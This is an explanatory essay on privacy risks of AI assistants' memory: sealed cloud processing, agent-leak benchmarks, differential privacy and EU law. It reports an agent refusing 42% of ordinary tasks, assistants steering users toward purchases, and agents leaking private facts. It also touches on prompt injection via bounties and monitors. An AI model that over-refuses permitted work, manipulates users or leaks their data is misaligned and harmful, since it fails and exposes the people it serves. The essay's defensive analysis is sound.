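Competition among AI companies should limit the harm any one of them can do. It also means no single company has everyone's records. Competition offers less protection against a government, which can buy data from all the companies or get court orders for it. It can also help a government find a willing supplier, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused its terms.

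Skeptics can also point out that AI still predicts individuals poorly, and that group events such as riots may depend on what one person does. But poor prediction protects people less when whoever uses the predictions loses little by being wrong. A seller who overestimates what a customer will pay loses the sale and so has a reason to be careful, while a secret police force that detains the wrong person loses very little.

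Courts and elections have a mixed record of limiting surveillance. In 1924, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the bureau that became the FBI to investigating crimes rather than opinions. The Senate Select Committee found that the limit lasted little more than a decade, until President Franklin Roosevelt asked for investigations of "subversive activities". Elected presidents later pushed for more surveillance, as when Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both pressed the CIA to look for foreign influence behind the peace movement. But a free press and an independent Congress exposed the Army's program and helped end it, and East Germans had neither. This suggests that the worst outcomes are much more likely where those institutions are already weak, or where someone uses AI to weaken them first.

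### Agents on the buyer's side

AI agents could also reduce the imbalance by working for the people others try to profile. If Ann's agent shops without revealing who she is, the seller can no longer single her out and may have to go back to charging everyone 8. The agent could also check a hundred other shops in seconds, which Ann would never have time to do. Agents for Uber drivers could compare the pay Uber offers each driver and show when it pays some of them less for the same trip.

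But to bargain well, the agent has to know that Ann would pay up to 10. She keeps this from the shop but reveals it to the company that runs the agent. If the company takes a fee on purchases, it may prefer a quick sale at 9 to a long search for one at 6. The agent can also make a mistake, as Muse apparently did when it suggested that Matt Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. A buyer who knows a seller's lowest price has little reason to offer more.

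### Does wide access spread the power?

Open-weight models seem to share this power only partly, because models spread much more easily than private data. They can give others a model that is as good at interpreting people as the one a company or government already has. But a company can publish a model without its users' records, and it should not publish those records, because that would expose the people in them to everyone at once.

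A landlord with 5,000 tenants and a tenants' association with 60 members could download the same model. The landlord could use it on years of payment records, repair requests and door-entry logs to find tenants who are too short of money to complain, or those most likely to start a rent strike. The association could use it to compare its members' leases and spot illegal fees. This would help the association, but it has far less data than the landlord, only what its members choose to share, and it lacks the landlord's power to raise rents or refuse to renew leases.

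The association could narrow the gap by persuading more tenants to share their leases and bills, so recruiting members might help it more than getting a better model. It would then have to protect this sensitive archive. Public institutions can also gather data, and the FTC's orders to the nine companies will give it records that no outsider could get by downloading software.

Wide access to these models spreads power when the data is already public. A journalist could use an open model to trace a politician's anonymous accounts, but a stalker could use the same model to identify a woman from her posts. She might be safer if only one company could do this than if anyone with a few dollars could.

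## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Nobody can take back what people have already posted. An assistant's notes are easier to protect, because one company holds them at first and someone decides what goes into them. But most safeguards restrain only some of those who might misuse the notes. Encryption, for instance, can stop a thief or a curious employee from reading them, but the assistant can still use them to talk its user into a loan.

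### Storing less

The surest way to protect a fact is not to store it, because then nobody can steal it, sell it or demand it with a warrant. The dinner assistant, for example, could delete the diets and addresses on Monday. Having to enter her relatives' allergies again next time would be a minor inconvenience for the host, but a company that competes on how well its assistant knows people has little reason to impose it. When OpenAI extended memory to free users, it turned the feature on automatically except in the EU, as Ireri notes, and its guidance told people to avoid entering anything they wouldn't want remembered.

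Deleting a fact is hard once an assistant has stored it. The assistant may already have copied it into a profile summary, an embedding and a backup, and erasing the original note leaves those copies in place. A court can also order a company to keep deleted conversations, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. If a company has trained a model on the data, full deletion may mean discarding the model. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition software it had built from users' pictures.

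Another option is to run the assistant on the user's own phone or laptop. The provider then never receives the notes, and police need the device itself to get them. But a thief or a controlling partner who knows the passcode can still read them all. Small devices also can't run the strongest models. Meta's smart glasses, for example, have to send some work to a data center (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

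### Sealed processing in the cloud

End-to-end encryption hides a message from everyone except the sender and the recipient. When the recipient is an AI model, as *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* points out, the computer running the model has to read the message to answer it, and that computer normally belongs to the provider. Apple, Google and Meta have each built cloud systems that try to seal this computer against its own operator. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an early version, for tasks such as summarizing messages. The version for Meta's glasses works in four steps:

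1. The glasses present an anonymous credential, which shows that they belong to a genuine user without showing which one.
2. A relay run by another company forwards the request, so that Meta can't easily trace it to an account.
3. The server proves which software it is running. The glasses compare this proof with a public ledger that Meta can add to but not rewrite, and send nothing if the two don't match.
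4. The model works on the data in a sealed part of the server. Anything the system keeps for later is encrypted with a key that the user's device supplies each time.

If all this works, a hacker who copies Meta's storage gets unreadable data, and so do police who serve Meta with a warrant. Outsiders can also check whether Meta keeps some of its promises. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* argues that verified code can enforce limits on what the company does with data. For example, if the approved program has no function for choosing ads, Meta can't secretly use the data for ads.

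Private AI clouds have weak points. Fastly and Cloudflare own Apple's relays. If they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user's request and send it to a compromised machine, according to *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*. The same essay reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's relay system that could have exposed users' identities. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed Meta's code, cautions that "no such review could ever be exhaustive".

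Hardware protections can also fail. Meta's system relies on AMD processors to encrypt a server's memory, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from AMD and Intel chips of this kind, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The company that owns the data center has that access, though few thieves do. Governments can also use legal orders to weaken protections. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud backup encryption from the UK after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

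Sealing makes it harder for the provider to fix problems. Pogorelec notes that Meta's engineers can't look into the sealed memory to find out why a request failed.

### A sealed assistant can still steer

Suppose the man who quarreled with his sister switches to the encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised. Meta can no longer read his notes, but Muse could still follow the instruction to track which nudges work on him. If Meta has trained Muse to favor suggestions that end in a purchase, Muse will still favor them. The proof in step 3 shows that the server runs the approved program, but it does not show whose interests the program serves.

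Sealing may even make such steering harder to discover, because neither the company nor a regulator can search conversations for signs of it. Researchers would have to rely on conversation histories donated by volunteers, as Dash and colleagues did.

Letting users read the assistant's files helps more with this problem than encryption does. Most users will never open them, but one TIME reporter did, and because Meta wrote the instructions for Muse generally, the findings matter to millions of people. Making the files readable barely reduces the assistant's usefulness, though anyone who gets into the account can read them too. The files also can't show preferences a model picked up in training, because nobody has written those down.

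### Contextual integrity

An agent can also do harm by telling the wrong person something. Most researchers who study this use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The flow respects privacy only if all five fit the norms of the situation.

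*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented man with mild high blood pressure and an income of $72,000. When his assistant books a physical exam, it should tell the doctor about his blood pressure but not his income. When it writes to a financial adviser, it should do the opposite. A rule that labelled each fact either secret or public would get at least one of these messages wrong. The terms on which information is shared also matter, since the doctor receives it in confidence and may not pass it to the man's employer.

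Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each and had models write messages for about 45 tasks per person. They counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once where it didn't belong. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. Small risks add up, so a fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each of 40 messages has a 33% chance of leaking at least once.

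The share of facts leaked ranged from 15% to 69% across the eight models compared. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 was used to label which facts belonged in which message, so its own score may somewhat overstate its performance.

### How agents did in 2026

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list, in a workspace that also held private items. The table shows four of the agents.

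| Agent | Included what was needed | Leaked something private | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 79% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% |

The average agent leaked in 68% of the 117 scenarios. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for situations that made other models leak. The ranking of the agents is more informative. Opus and Grok were about equally useful, but Grok leaked almost seven times as often, so a buyer who compared agents only on task completion would miss the difference. Even Opus overshared when it had to work through a live screen. When asked to send a colleague named Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, it sent all 12 items, including those about the vet and the dry cleaner.

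Agents in daily use handle one task after another. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars and notes. The models completed most of the work, but they got through only 13% to 53% of the sequences without a leak. The best model avoided leaks in 89.5% of single tasks, and at that rate it would get through six tasks in a row without a leak about 51% of the time. In an earlier trial, an agent planning a family reunion sent a vendor and the family group an itinerary that revealed relatives' health needs and a separation.

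Telling an agent to protect privacy hardly helps. In Staab and colleagues' test, such an instruction changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for one model. More specific instructions can work much better. When Goel and Gurevych had three agents first name the recipient and what would be appropriate to tell that person, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 52% to 16%, and the agents included the necessary information in 86% of scenarios instead of 63%. Software that blacked out suspicious details afterward also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that only 23% of the messages still contained what the recipient needed.

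Staab and colleagues went further and had the agent plan each task in advance, including what each recipient could infer from what they already knew. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of leak-free sequences from 52% to 82% but lowered the average task-completion score from 0.85 to 0.76. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the planning took nearly four times as long. GPT-5.4 could reach 98% if the researchers counted leaks the user had approved as acceptable, but it asked for approval in 89% of tasks. The simulated user accepted nearly everything, and a real one might soon do the same. Matt Robb, for example, had chosen "always allow" before Muse gave out his address.

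Office agents face the same trade-off. In *CI-Work* (2026), Fu, Qin and colleagues found that models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with violation rates of 16% to 51%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that tuning a model to be helpful may cause it to start adding stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

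A more reliable approach is to keep the private fact away from the model, as Claude's separate project memories are meant to do. The drawback is that the assistant can't warn a user that a sales trip clashes with a hospital appointment recorded in another project. Researchers know little about how well milder forms of separation work, such as grouping notes by subject, because earlier tests gave models all their memories as one flat list, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) observes. None of these measures restricts the provider, which still holds all the memories.

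### Differential privacy for shared lessons

Muse's agents remove names before they share lessons with one another, but removing names often fails to hide who someone is. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise so that any result would be almost as likely if one person's data were different. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

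P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

The number ε sets how much one person can affect the odds, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose Meta wants to know how many users respond better to nudges after 10 PM. Each user's agent flips a coin. If it lands heads, the agent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the agent flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A user who responds better at night produces a yes 75% of the time, and any other user 25% of the time. A yes is three times as likely from the first kind of user, which makes the differential privacy parameter ε about 1.1, but it doesn't prove that a particular user responds better at night.

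Meta can still estimate the total. If 40% of 10,000 agents answer yes, the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%, with a typical error of one percentage point. With 100 agents the typical error is ten points, so the method suits large companies and common habits better than small groups. The protection also weakens with repeated questions about the same person. Ten such questions could shift the odds by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, so the company has to limit how many it asks.

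None of this stops Meta from learning that nearly a third of its users are easier to influence late at night.

### What EU law forbids

The EU's GDPR restricts secondary use through its principle of purpose limitation, which requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. A company that reads a calendar to plan a dinner can't simply reuse the data to sell credit.

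The GDPR is much more effective against companies that want European customers than against those that don't need them. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI more than €90 million for building a face recognition database from photos it collected from the internet. Clearview is an American company with no office in the EU, and it has paid little or none of these fines.

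The legal text may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November 2025 package in which the European Commission proposed changing both the GDPR and the AI Act to cut companies' costs. Under the original proposal, data would count as personal only for a holder with realistic means of identifying the person. Cheap deanonymization should make data count as personal for more holders, if regulators keep up with what the tools can do.

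The AI Act regulates what companies do with AI, whatever data they use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, including those on harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and social scoring. The ninth, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

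The ban on social scoring resembles contextual integrity because it covers scores based on people's behavior or character that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context. For example, a landlord might turn down a tenant because an assistant recorded quarrels with her relatives. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and social or economic hardship, so it might apply to an assistant that pushes a bad loan on someone in debt. Like the ban on manipulation, it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation, and a nudge to one person leaves little evidence for a regulator to find. The Act does not apply to military or national security uses.

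In June 2026 the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the amendments, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and national governments approved them later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments added the ninth ban, left the other eight in place, and postponed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, until at least December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay also means that job applicants whom software wrongly rejects will wait longer for protection.

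EU rules for makers of general-purpose AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Makers of the most capable models who sign the accompanying voluntary code agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This assessment is one of the few legal measures aimed at what a model has learned to do. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

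### A duty of loyalty

AI agents have no duty to act in their users' best interest, as EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* points out, although the word "agent" may suggest a duty like the one a lawyer owes a client. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding sensitive data about people should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Others have since developed this into a duty of loyalty, which would bar a company from using what it knows about people against them.

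A duty of loyalty would cover steering of users that encryption and the AI Act miss. If an assistant recommends a lender because the lender pays a commission, when a cheaper loan is available, the assistant's company has been disloyal even if nobody else read the user's notes and the harm was modest. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company living on advertising can't be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once. A subscription service might find it easier. Senator Brian Schatz put a duty of loyalty into a US bill in 2018, but Congress has not passed it, so there is no enforcement record.

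The duty would also protect only the user. An assistant loyal to the brother might use information about his sister's finances to get him better terms on the loan.

### Taking memory to another provider

Laws can also make it easier to leave an assistant. The GDPR gives people the right to receive the data they have provided in a form that another company's software can read. European regulators interpret this to include records of a person's activity but not the company's own inferences. So the man could take his conversations with him, but might not get the assistant's conclusion that he gives in when tired. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time access to data from their designated services.

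Letting users move their data can leave a second copy for thieves to steal, and it gives anyone who breaks into the account a quick way to take everything at once. A waiting period and a warning to the user would help, though the wait would slow moves for honest users.

A user's history also contains private information about other people, as did the Facebook data that reached Cambridge Analytica. A company could remove facts about other people before transferring the history, but a user hosting a dinner would want to keep the record of their relatives' allergies.

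### Company rules, and the need to see abuse

Companies also rely on use policies, contracts and models trained to refuse prohibited requests. These work best against ordinary users who ask openly, but even then only partly: ChatGPT has helped with requests for surveillance tools. Contracts are weaker against a powerful customer. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits on the Pentagon, which found other suppliers. Nobody can enforce a use policy on an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

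Enforcing a policy requires seeing what people do, which conflicts with sealed processing. OpenAI found the accounts people were using to build a protest-monitoring tool because it could read what they had typed. If those conversations had been sealed, the protesters would have lost that protection.

Safety checks that run inside the encrypted system could solve part of the problem. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes separate models that run on each user's cloud machine and inspect the main model's inputs and outputs for hidden instructions and other threats. In an encrypted version, such models could block a request without anyone at Meta reading it. They would struggle to detect a project that someone had split into harmless-looking parts across 100 accounts. Letting the models report suspicious users would catch more abuse, but a government could demand to use the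 reporting channel for its own purposes.

Meta also pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding flaws, including up to $130,000 for finding a way to plant instructions in one user's agent. This protects against outside attackers but doesn't address Meta's own aims.

### People with no settings to change

The sister in Leeds can't turn off a memory in her brother's account. Sealing that account protects her from Meta's staff but not from her brother or his assistant. The problem is plainer with smart glasses, which record whoever is nearby. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, told Fried that confidential processing doesn't solve the problem of putting surveillance devices into the world. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that workers in Kenya viewed intimate scenes from users' glasses while reviewing material to train Meta's AI. Sealed processing would stop workers from seeing such scenes,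 but the people in them would still not have agreed to be recorded.

EU law gives non-users rights. In 2021 Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for not properly informing people without accounts whose phone numbers it had taken from users' contact lists. WhatsApp challenged the fine in court. California's Delete Act covers data brokers but doesn't cover a relative's AI assistant.

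These rights are hard to apply to sealed memory. If the sister asks Meta for everything it holds about her, Meta would have to search the notes of every user who knows her, which it couldn't do if the notes were encrypted. The GDPR largely excuses a company from such requests if it can show that it is unable to identify the person in its data. If Meta could answer, it might have to show her what her brother had confided to his assistant.

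Default settings would probably protect her better than requests would. An assistant could keep facts about other people only as long as a task needs them, avoid guessing at their health or feelings, and leave them out of training and shared lessons. Her brother would lose a little convenience. Only the provider can set these defaults, and a company that wants richer notes will do so only if a law or unhappy customers force it to.

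In the table, outsiders include thieves, strangers and anyone an agent tells by mistake.

| Safeguard | Outsiders | Provider | State | System's own objective | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing less | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Users repeat themselves |
| Processing on the device | Some | Strong | Some | None | Weaker models |
| Sealed cloud | Some | Strong if the seal holds | Some | None | Abuse and faults are harder to find |
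| Memory separated by context | Some | None | None | Little | Missed connections |
| Full deletion | Some | Some | Some | Little | Lost history, hard to verify |
| Readable files | Little | Some | None | Some | Intruders can read them too |
| Differential privacy | Some | Some, for individuals | Some | None | Poor accuracy for small groups |
| Purpose limitation | Little | Some, where enforced | Some | Little | Fewer new uses of data |
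| AI Act bans | Little | Some | Some, but not in national security | Some, if harm is significant | Compliance, disputes over borderline cases |
| Duty of loyalty | None | Untested | None | Untested | Conflicts with ad revenue |
| Portability | Makes theft easier | Some | None | Some | A second copy |
| Company rules and refusals | Some | Little | Little | Little | Blocked legitimate requests |
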